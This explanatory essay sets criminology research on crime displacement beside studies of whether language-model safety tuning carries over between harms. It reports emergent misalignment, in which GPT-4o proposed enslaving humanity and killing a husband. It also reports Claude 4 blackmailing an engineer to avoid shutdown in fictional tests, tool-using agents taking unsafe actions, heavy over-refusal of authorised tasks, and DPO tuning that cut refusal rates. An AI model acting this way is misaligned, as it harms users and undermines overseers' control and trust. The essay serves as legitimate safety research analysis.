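Diffusion also makes evaluation harder. When London Underground installed cameras in some stations, thefts and robberies fell in nearby stations too. An evaluator who used the nearby stations as a comparison group would conclude that the cameras had done little. Displacement produces the opposite error, because crimes that move into the comparison area make the intervention look better than it was.

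### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many of these tested for side effects in several places or offences, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center's breakdown by type, which adds up to 572, shows where each appeared.

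| Type | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence (crime-switch) | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement and diffusion are evenly balanced in the bottom row because of the spatial tests. In every other row displacement is more common, and together those rows show displacement in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. Crime-switch displacement follows this less favourable pattern, but about three-quarters of the tests for it found none.

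These percentages measure how often researchers saw a side effect, not how large it was. They are also fairly uncertain. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. A rise in burglary on the next street counts as evidence of displacement even if something else caused it.

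Only 13 studies had the data to estimate net effects. For these, Guerette and Bowers used the weighted displacement quotient, which is the ratio of the change in a nearby area to the change in the target area. When crime did move, the amount was on average smaller than the reduction at the target. Windle and Farrell go further, writing that displacement was never complete in the 102 studies. The evidence does not support this claim, because most of the studies lacked the data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented.

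Guerette and Bowers left out evaluations of targeted police tactics. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, filled that gap with 44 studies of crackdowns, extra patrols and similar operations. For 16 of them they had crime counts from before and after the operation in the target area, a neighbouring area and a separate comparison area. If *N* is the count in the neighbouring area and *C* the count in the comparison area, their measure of the side effect is

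(*N* before × *C* after) / (*N* after × *C* before).

A value above 1 means that crime fell more, or rose less, in the neighbouring area than in the comparison area, which suggests diffusion, and a value below 1 suggests displacement. Some studies reported several results, and using the most favourable ones gave an average of 1.14, or about 12% less crime in neighbouring areas than expected from the comparison areas. Using the least favourable ones gave 1.04, which could easily be chance. Crime in the target areas fell significantly either way. So the typical operation did not move crime into neighbouring areas, but the evidence that it reduced crime there is weak. 3ie, an organisation that funds and appraises impact evaluations, gives the review by Bowers and colleagues a confidence rating of "Low".

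Results are similar for larger areas. In 2014, criminologists pooled 20 studies of interventions in medium-sized or large areas and found that crime fell in the target areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion on average. A 2019 update on hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets with the most crime, drew on 40 tests of side effects and found a small but significant diffusion of benefits.

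A newer review is less reassuring about how often displacement occurs. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, by the British security research centre CREST, covers studies published up to March 2021. Displacement was found in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, and diffusion in 30 of the 33 that looked for it. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely, but the comparison is shaky because fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion, and researchers may be more inclined to look for it when they already suspect it.

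### Distant places and other offences

The main weakness of this literature is that its studies can miss displacement. Most tests of spatial displacement cover only the streets around the target. That is a sensible place to start, since offenders prefer familiar ground, but these tests would miss a trafficker who moves to another country. Offenders may also take up crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, or that victims seldom report.

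Switches between offences are especially hard to detect. The criminologist Ken Pease points out that if burglars scatter into robbery, cheque fraud, drug dealing and so on, "even total displacement would be undetectable". Suppose a scheme prevents 100 burglaries but displacement is total, so the burglars commit 100 other offences instead, ten in each of ten categories. If each category normally has about 400 offences a year, its count will vary by about 20 by chance, so nobody will notice ten more. Adding the categories together helps only a little, because a total of 4,000 will vary by about 63. An ordinary evaluation would probably report no displacement.

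CREST found only two studies that reported a change of crime type. In one, thefts of vehicles and bicycles, thefts from people and robberies all increased after a scheme fitted burglary security devices. CREST also says that researchers know far less about this kind of displacement than about spatial displacement, so the low count may not mean that it is rare.

The New Deal for Communities was a British programme to improve deprived neighbourhoods. The Center reports on an evaluation of 383 zones around these neighbourhoods, in which other offences declined in 21% to 25% of zones and increased in no more than 5%. This is some evidence against crime-switching, but a broad neighbourhood programme may reduce the motives for crime as well as the opportunities, while a lock reduces only the opportunities.

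### The Bogotá experiment

Most hot-spot studies are also small, with fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes a far larger test, run with the city of Bogotá. The researchers randomly assigned 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, to eight months of extra policing, better lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. Police increased patrol time on 756 segments from about 92 to 169 minutes a day. The researchers also tracked reported crime on tens of thousands of streets within 250 metres of those in the experiment.

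Reported crimes fell by an estimated 101 on the treated streets and rose by 914 on surrounding streets. The table shows the combined effect by type of crime.

| Reported crimes | Estimated change over eight months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults only | −60 | −176 to +56 |

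None of these changes is statistically significant. The difference between property and violent crime is stronger evidence, although at *p* = 0.071 it also misses the usual 5% threshold. Blattman and colleagues explain the difference by how long motives last. A thief who sees a patrol still wants money and can walk to the next street, while a patrol that prevents a drunken fight may prevent it for good. Arrests did not increase on the treated streets, so the police were not reducing crime by taking offenders off the streets. Nothing in the figures suggests that violent offenders had turned to theft, so this is evidence that spatial displacement varies by offence, not that offenders switch crimes.

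The experiment shows how easily a small study could miss displacement. Extra policing added an estimated 0.017 crimes per nearby street over eight months, or about one for every 60 streets. The total is large only because there were about 52,000 such streets.

Multiplying by 52,000 also magnifies errors, and the total of 914 is hard to explain as displacement. Similar streets without extra attention averaged 0.74 reported crimes, so the 882 treated streets would have had about 650 in total. Even if the police had driven out all of them, 914 could not have moved next door. Much of the estimated increase must be noise, unless the patrols created new crime. When the researchers counted the treated streets nearby, instead of noting whether there were any, the estimated effect on neighbouring streets changed sign and was far from significant.

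In the published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues emphasise that the experiment rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2%. The treated streets accounted for only about 2% of the city's reported crime in the first place, so the result is good evidence against a large diffusion of benefits in Bogotá, but it does not show that displacement cancelled out the gains.

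Blattman and colleagues also question the earlier reviews. In one meta-analysis of hot-spot policing, eight of 13 estimates of side effects had *p*-values below 0.001, although the median study had fewer than 30 treated places. Even the Bogotá experiment was not that precise. Blattman and colleagues suspect that the older studies understated their uncertainty, and they advise policymakers to treat the direction of side effects as unknown. That advice seems right for property crime, but it doesn't support the strict balloon effect as a general rule, which would require the displaced harm to always equal the gain.

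### The containment hypothesis

Windle and Farrell apply the criminologists' argument to drugs. If displacement is usually partial and benefits often spread, they need to explain why the drug trade has grown despite decades of enforcement. They argue that other forces drove the growth. Better farming methods raised the yields of illegal crops, increased air and sea freight gave smugglers more cover, and trade agreements reduced border checks. From this they infer the containment hypothesis.

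Let *Q*₁ be the size of the trade today and *Q*₀ the size it would have reached without enforcement. *Q*₀ is greater than *Q*₁ under containment, equal to it under the strict balloon effect, and smaller under the expanding balloon. Only *Q*₁ is observable. Windle and Farrell concede that *Q*₀ "cannot be known", which is a fair objection to anyone who cites record coca harvests as proof that enforcement fails. The objection applies equally to their own argument, because they can credit enforcement if the trade shrinks and, if it grows, say that it would otherwise have grown more. The causes they list explain how the trade could grow despite effective enforcement, but they do not show that enforcement was effective.

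Their case for diffusion in the drug trade is also mostly hypothetical. They suggest that farmers might give up poppy after seeing soldiers destroy a neighbour's field, or that traffickers might abandon several routes after losing one, but the studies behind their optimism are largely about other crimes. Thailand, one of their examples of success, reduced its opium production to almost nothing. They accept that this may have encouraged production in Laos and perhaps, in the longer term, Afghanistan. Although Thailand met its own goals, the effect on total opium production is uncertain.

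The containment hypothesis and the balloon effect can both be partly right because they concern different comparisons. The containment hypothesis compares today's enforcement with none at all, while most arguments about the balloon effect concern one more crackdown. Prohibition could keep the drug trade much smaller than a legal market would be, even if an additional raid did little except move a crop. Experiments like Bogotá's can measure the effect of additional enforcement, but measuring the effect of existing enforcement the same way would require abolishing it in randomly chosen regions, which no government is likely to do.

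Chatbot developers have an easier task, since for the model itself a copy from before safety tuning supplies the missing comparison.

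## The view that safety training carries over to other harms

If several harms have a common cause inside a model, tuning against one should reduce the others too, much as closing the North London red-light area also reduced burglary. Meng and colleagues would call this a synergy. The best-known evidence for a common cause comes from experiments that made models worse.

### How insecure code led to malicious advice

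In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the request had not asked for. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language press release *人工知能*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* reports that when a user was fed up with their husband, the model suggested having him killed.

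Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour far outside it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not have this effect. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code in a harmless educational setting, where the answers were flawed but deceived nobody. The flaws alone therefore did not make the model malicious.

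The effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. Because this method gives the model only a numerical reward, the model can't have been copying malice from example answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that training activated something already present in the model.

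### Shared features and a quick reversal

To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Ten features affected misalignment most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

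One proposed explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. On this account, training the model on insecure code strengthens a villainous character because that is an easy way to make such code more likely, and the character's other habits become more likely too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four downloadable models. In well-behaved models, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Harmful training also weakened features connected with safety and with the model's identity as an assistant, as one would expect if many harms depend on the same few internal features.

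Corrective training quickly reduced misalignment but did not fully undo it. Wang and colleagues took the model they had made misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps, using about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Retraining for the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

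Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists rival explanations, including personas, the intent that the training data implies, and properties of the training process. Suppressing the persona is also difficult. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two attempts to penalise misaligned features during training. Both failed because the model learned the same traits by another internal route. A stricter method, which blocked the relevant direction completely, kept working through a second pass over the data.

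### Why good behaviour may not spread the same way

Harms that rise together may not fall together. The quick reversal is limited evidence that they do, because it returned GPT-4o to a state that OpenAI had already trained it to reach. A developer who wants to make an ordinary chatbot safer than it has ever been has no earlier state to restore.

Examples of good behavior may also teach a model less about character than examples of bad behavior. A helpful assistant would have little reason to slip a security hole into someone's program, so thousands of such answers strongly suggest malice. A refusal to explain lock-picking could come from a kind assistant, a timid one, or one with a rule about locks. If the model learns only the rule, the training won't carry over to harassment or fraud.

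Evidence also suggests that the two kinds of spread depend on different parameters. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that a model needs to answer harmful requests but not ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Removing at most about 0.001% of the parameters made harmful answers much rarer, even when the researchers bypassed the model's refusals. But it did not prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different small set of parameters. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests.

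The same study contains better evidence for carry-over. Orgad and colleagues identified parameters using one category of harm, removed them, and tested the model on another category, leaving out requests that belonged to both, such as malware that steals personal data. Removing the parameters tied to malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The effect carried over strongly between almost all pairs of categories. However, the altered models refused harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about money. Developers don't normally make chatbots safer by deleting parameters, so although these results show that different harms rely on shared parameters, they don't show that safety tuning acts on those parameters.

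### Tests on held-out harms

A more direct test is to tune a model against some harms and score it on others that the training data left out. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with Mistral-7B, a small model, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They first trained it to be helpful without any safety tuning, and at that stage it gave harmful answers to 92% of the 240 test requests.

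They then tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many harms for the "broad" copies, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" copies. The researchers removed every example involving weapons from the harassment set and every example involving misinformation from the illegal-acts set, then tested the narrow copies on the missing categories. They repeated the experiment with four sets of written principles, three based on ethical theories and one on subordination to humans. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful.

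| Principles | Chemical and biological: harassment tuning | Chemical and biological: broad tuning | Misinformation: illegal-acts tuning | Misinformation: broad tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 97.6 | 97.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 44.3 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Deontology (duties) | 36.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Consequentialism | 31.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 5.2 |
| Subordination | 44.3 | 10.5 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

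Averaged over the four sets of principles, harassment tuning reduced chemical and biological harm about two-thirds as much as broad tuning did. Illegal-acts tuning reduced misinformation about 86% as much as broad tuning did. This is a lot of carry-over from 500 examples, but the harassment-tuned models still gave harmful answers to roughly two in five chemical and biological requests, which is too many for a developer to accept.

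Harm fell in all six categories for every narrow model, but there was almost no room for a rise because the starting model already gave harmful answers between 86% and 98% of the time, depending on the category. A model can also do well in all six categories by refusing, so the results are weak evidence about whether tuning against harassment affects privacy leaks or stereotypes. Del Pinal and colleagues dropped a seventh category, copyright, partly because even the broadly tuned models did badly on it.

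The effects of tuning also extended beyond safety. Harassment tuning with consequentialist principles raised the model's agreement with utilitarian statements from 61% to 84% and cut its agreement with statements about moral duty from 63% to 32%, although the tuning data contained no such questions. If a few hundred refusals can change a model's stated ethical views, they could presumably also strengthen a less desirable trait.

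How well safety tuning carries over to other harms depends partly on the training data. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared datasets for the safety tuning of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Only one dataset, STAR-1, made the models consistently safer across harm categories. Others gave small gains or made safety worse. The paper attributes the weakness of this kind of tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had learned before. Such forgetting could plausibly increase a harm without any pressure for the suppressed harm to reappear elsewhere.

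### Harms left untouched and harms increased

When carry-over fails, the result can look like a balloon effect. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60% of requests in category A and 60% in category B, and tuning against A lowers its rate to 5% but leaves B at 60%. If the test has equal numbers of requests in each category, B's share of the harmful answers rises from 50% to 92%. This is incomplete coverage, but someone who saw only the tuned model might conclude that the harm had moved to B. For that to be true, the tuning would have to raise B's rate above 60%.

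A developer can fix incomplete coverage by adding examples of B, and until then the work on A still helps without making B worse. With displacement, the developer has to weigh the gain on A against the loss on B.

Much of the evidence that chatbot safety fails to transfer comes from studies that didn't measure the models before safety training. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five models on harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in chat and then with software tools that could, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe action once it had tools. Command R had the lowest rate, but it rarely used its tools, and whenever it used them on a harmful request, the action was unsafe.

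This gap is serious because a refusal in chat does little good if the same model will make the transfer. But the models might have been at least as willing to misuse tools before they were trained to refuse in chat. Yang, Mi and Huang (2026) report the opposite failure in *AgentBoundary*, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Safety training may well have caused some of that excess caution, but confirming this would also require a comparison with an earlier version.

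### From chat to agent tasks

Anthropic has investigated one such gap in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Anthropic's training had mostly failed to prevent this behaviour rather than encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat, and when the model acted on its own in unfamiliar situations, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning made such behaviour rarer even without the new remedies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training was causing it.

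Their attempts to close the gap show that carry-over depends heavily on what the examples teach. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits of other misbehaviour.

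A different dataset, made up of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The assistant in these chats had no tools and nothing to gain. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour generalises better than demonstrating it. They were testing their own company's models on a limited set of scenarios, but their explanation is more believable because their most obvious remedy failed.

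### From English to other languages

Safety tuning also carries over unevenly between languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that safety learned in languages with plenty of training text often weakens in languages with little. Most of the studies it covers attribute this to pretraining, which gives the model a poorer grasp of those languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns that represent safety in English, though this evidence is correlational.

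Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) measured the spread directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers had stripped of the ability to refuse, tuned them on 2,889 English examples using DPO, and tested them in 12 European languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the larger, 70-billion-parameter model answered harmfully.

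| Language | Meta's standard version | Refusals removed | After English-only tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.3 | 81.1 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.9 | 55.1 | 0.4 |
| Slovak | 2.4 | 72.1 | 13.5 |
| Slovenian | 7.4 | 73.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 3.0 | 67.9 | 5.1 |

Tuning on English examples alone made the model much safer in every language, though less so in Slovak and Slovenian. Tuning on all 12 languages brought the average down to 0.5%, but it also used twelve times as many examples, so the two results differ in more than language. In the smaller model, English-only tuning did slightly better than tuning on all 12 languages, averaging 2.5% against 3.5%. As with the reversal of emergent misalignment, the tuning may partly have restored refusals that Meta had already taught the model, which would make carry-over look easier than it is.

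The choice of baseline can also make a balloon effect appear where there is none. The researchers tuned a version of Meta's model that had no refusals, and English examples cut its harmful answers in Slovenian by 53 percentage points. But compared with Meta's standard version, the English-tuned model is safer in English and far more harmful in Slovenian, which makes it look as if the tuning moved harm from one language to the other.

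## Whether anything in a model is conserved when a response is suppressed

A strict balloon effect needs something that persists while its outlet changes, as the demand for opioids persisted when OxyContin became harder to misuse. In a language model, the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so the other responses together gain exactly the probability that a suppressed response loses. This can make safety tuning backfire, but the rule applies to each prompt separately and does not fix the total amount of harm.

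### Where the probability goes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account. The model refuses with probability 0.70, gives harmful instructions with probability 0.20 and evades the question with probability 0.10. Tuning then cuts the probability of harmful instructions to 0.02, so the combined probability of refusal and evasion rises by 0.18.

The split depends on how tuning changes the model's scores. A model gives each option a score *s*, and the option's probability is e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over all options. (Chatbots do this for one word or piece of a word at a time, but the same principle applies to whole responses.) If tuning lowers only the score of the instructions, refusal and evasion keep their ratio of 7 to 1, so refusal rises to about 0.86 and evasion to about 0.12. Real tuning changes many scores at once, so the whole 0.18 could instead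 go to evasion, which would annoy users but not hurt the neighbour.

Either way, probability obeys *y* = *x* exactly, while the chance of a harmful answer falls by nine-tenths.

Harm can move only if the model has another harmful response to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks for a joke about nurses, and the model responds with a stereotyped joke with probability 0.30, a crude insult with probability 0.10 and a harmless joke with probability 0.60. If tuning lowers only the score of the stereotyped joke, cutting its probability to 0.03, the insult rises to 0.14 and the harmless joke to 0.83. The insult gains about 14% of the probability that the stereotyped joke lost.

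In general this share is *h*/(1 − *p*), where *p* and *h* are the starting probabilities of the suppressed harm and the other harm. It reaches 100% only if the model gave no harmless responses before suppression. In the study of character names, most of the probability taken from the banned favourites likewise went to names that rarely repeat.

### How preference training can backfire

Preference training gives developers less control over where the probability goes. For a prompt *x* with a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, DPO minimises the loss

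−ln σ( β [ ln(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − ln(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and σ is an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. The loss falls whenever the probability of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one, even if both probabilities fall.

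The next table shows an invented case in which the chosen and rejected responses are both refusals, with β set to 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rejected refusal | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Evasion | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Training has lowered the total probability of refusing from 0.70 to 0.33, and harmful instructions are now the most likely response. The loss still improved, from 0.69 to 0.13, because the chosen refusal went from 1.3 times as likely as the rejected one to 10 times as likely.

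*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a case where training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen response, ln π(*y*⁺|*x*), over the training examples. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability, such as a reworded refusal, are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

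They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt, in which the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and it was among the three largest increases in all eight runs they analysed. By step 25, though, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no".

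They explain this using the vector, or list of numbers, that a model stores for each word in its vocabulary. To get a word's score, the model multiplies that vector by another that represents the text so far. Training on a single pair pushes the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Because "No" and "Never" are both negative, the subtraction removes much of the negative meaning, and "Yes" may fit what remains better than "No" does.

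In an invented example, each word's vector has two numbers, the first for negation and the second for being a direct answer. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1) − (1.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1), and each word's score changes by the dot product of its vector and this difference.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
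| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

"No" is now 21 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, but the likeliest answer is "Yes".

### Refusals that made a model refuse less

The same thing happened in a realistic attempt at safety tuning. Razin and colleagues tried to make Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. They had the model write two responses to each unsafe prompt and marked a refusal as better than an answer. When both responses were refusals or both were answers, they used a scoring model to rank them. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

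After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate for Google's Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models' refusal rates dropped similarly on prompts they had not been trained on. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so these drops were not a trade of safety for usefulness.

To predict which pairs cause the problem, they derived a similarity score called CHES. Let *H*⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the words of the chosen response, and *H*⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

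CHES = *H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − ‖*H*⁺‖².

The similarity score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests that trained models on groups of 512 examples with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters that differed between two responses did not predict this loss of probability.

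Filtering the pairs by a length-adjusted version of the score solved the problem. Keeping only the 5% with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

This is good evidence that tuning against a harm can increase it, although the models were small and most developers would not build a safety dataset mainly out of pairs of refusals. The tuning made the models more willing to answer the requests it was meant to block, but the experiment did not test whether any other category of harm grew.

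### The squeezing effect

Chosen responses can also lose probability because of how training pushes rejected ones down. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. In the simplest case, a step of size *η* against a rejected response subtracts *η* from that response's score. The step also adds *η* times each response's current probability to that response's score, so responses that were already likely get the biggest boost. The table shows one step with *η* = 1, leaving out the upward push that DPO also gives the chosen response.

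| Response | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 0.700 | 0.806 | +0.106 |
| Chosen | 0.200 | 0.140 | −0.060 |
| Another response | 0.080 | 0.050 | −0.030 |
| Rejected | 0.020 | 0.004 | −0.016 |

The favourite gains almost seven times as much as the rejected response loses. The extra gain comes from the chosen and remaining responses, so the total would seem to grow if only the first two were tracked.

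Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability of many kinds of response while training small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and reworded versions of both all became less likely. The lost probability went to whichever word was already most likely at each position, and the log-probability of the text made up of those words rose from −113 to −63. Those words need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models start repeating phrases after long preference training.

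The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, so it grows as training pushes that response down further. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason chosen responses become less likely late in DPO training. It probably explains less of the collapse in Llama's refusals, because the model had written both responses in each pair, so neither was especially unlikely at the start.

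Whether squeezing makes a model more dangerous depends on which response the model is already most likely to give. Squeezing should make refusal even more likely if the model would usually refuse the request, and compliance even more likely if it would usually comply.

Ren and Sutherland propose training the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO. This raises the probability of the rejected response, which weakens the squeeze. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The drawback for safety tuning is that the rejected responses may be harmful, and the developer would first be teaching the model to produce them.

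### What newer training methods change

Later work has made likelihood displacement easier to avoid. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of it to the penalty that DPO uses to keep a model near its starting point. The penalty depends on *t* ln *t*, where *t* is a response's new probability divided by its old one. This function is lowest at *t* = 1/e, or about 0.37, but ideally it would be lowest at 1. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a flawed version of the training problem in which, under mild conditions, the best solutions leave every response in the data with at most 37% of its original probability.

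Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (ln *t*)²/2, which is lowest at *t* = 1. It works like DPO with a β that doubles whenever a response's probability halves, so resistance to further decline grows as the chosen response becomes less likely. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Other remedies act more directly on the chosen response. The supervised term in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) largely prevents the response's probability from falling. *ACPO* (2026) keeps that probability fairly steady in models that handle both images and text by directing most of the training pressure at the rejected response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that much of the displacement comes from a few words whose probability collapses, and adds a term targeting those words to reduce it.

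Keeping the chosen response's probability from falling does not determine which other responses become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tested this with four prompts, each with four possible responses, two of which were missing from the training data. DPOP, a variant of DPO, stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it. Like plain DPO, it tended to shift probability to the missing responses. In safety tuning, those could be harmful answers that nobody thought to include.

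*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) challenges filtering by training on the difficult pairs instead of discarding them, and reports better general quality than several methods designed to prevent displacement. It is unclear how much any of these methods improves chatbots overall, since *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original.

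### Why harm categories do not share a total

The probabilities of a model's possible responses must add up to 1 for each prompt separately, and no rule connects the probabilities for one prompt to those for another. Suppose the model from the first example also reveals a stranger's telephone number with probability 0.30 when a user asks for it. The developer then tunes the model not to help people break into email accounts. The laws of probability allow every outcome in this table.

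| Outcome | Email break-in | Telephone number | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Tuning carries over | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| No interaction | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Partial displacement | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Strict balloon effect | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

If the harmful response to a prompt becomes less likely, the harmless responses to that same prompt, such as a refusal, become more likely by the same total amount, and vice versa. The strict balloon effect is therefore possible, but it would be a coincidence unless some further mechanism linked the two prompts.

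Ren and Sutherland give a formula for how a small training step on one prompt, *x*ᵤ, changes the model's response to another, *x*ₒ:

Δ ln π(·|*x*ₒ) ≈ −*η* *A*(*x*ₒ) *K*(*x*ₒ, *x*ᵤ) *G*(*x*ᵤ, *y*ᵤ).

*G* is the push that the training example gives to the scores. *K* measures how similar the two prompts are inside the model and determines how much of that push reaches the second prompt. If *K* is near zero, the second prompt's responses barely change. *A* converts the change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. Only *A* enforces the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, and it does so only for *x*ₒ.

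Training a network that classifies handwritten digits on a picture of a 4 made it more likely to classify a similar-looking digit, such as a 9, as a 4, and hardly affected how it classified digits that looked different. Tuning against one harm could likewise raise or lower another if the prompts for the two have enough in common, for instance because the model uses some of the same neurons for both. But the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the data.

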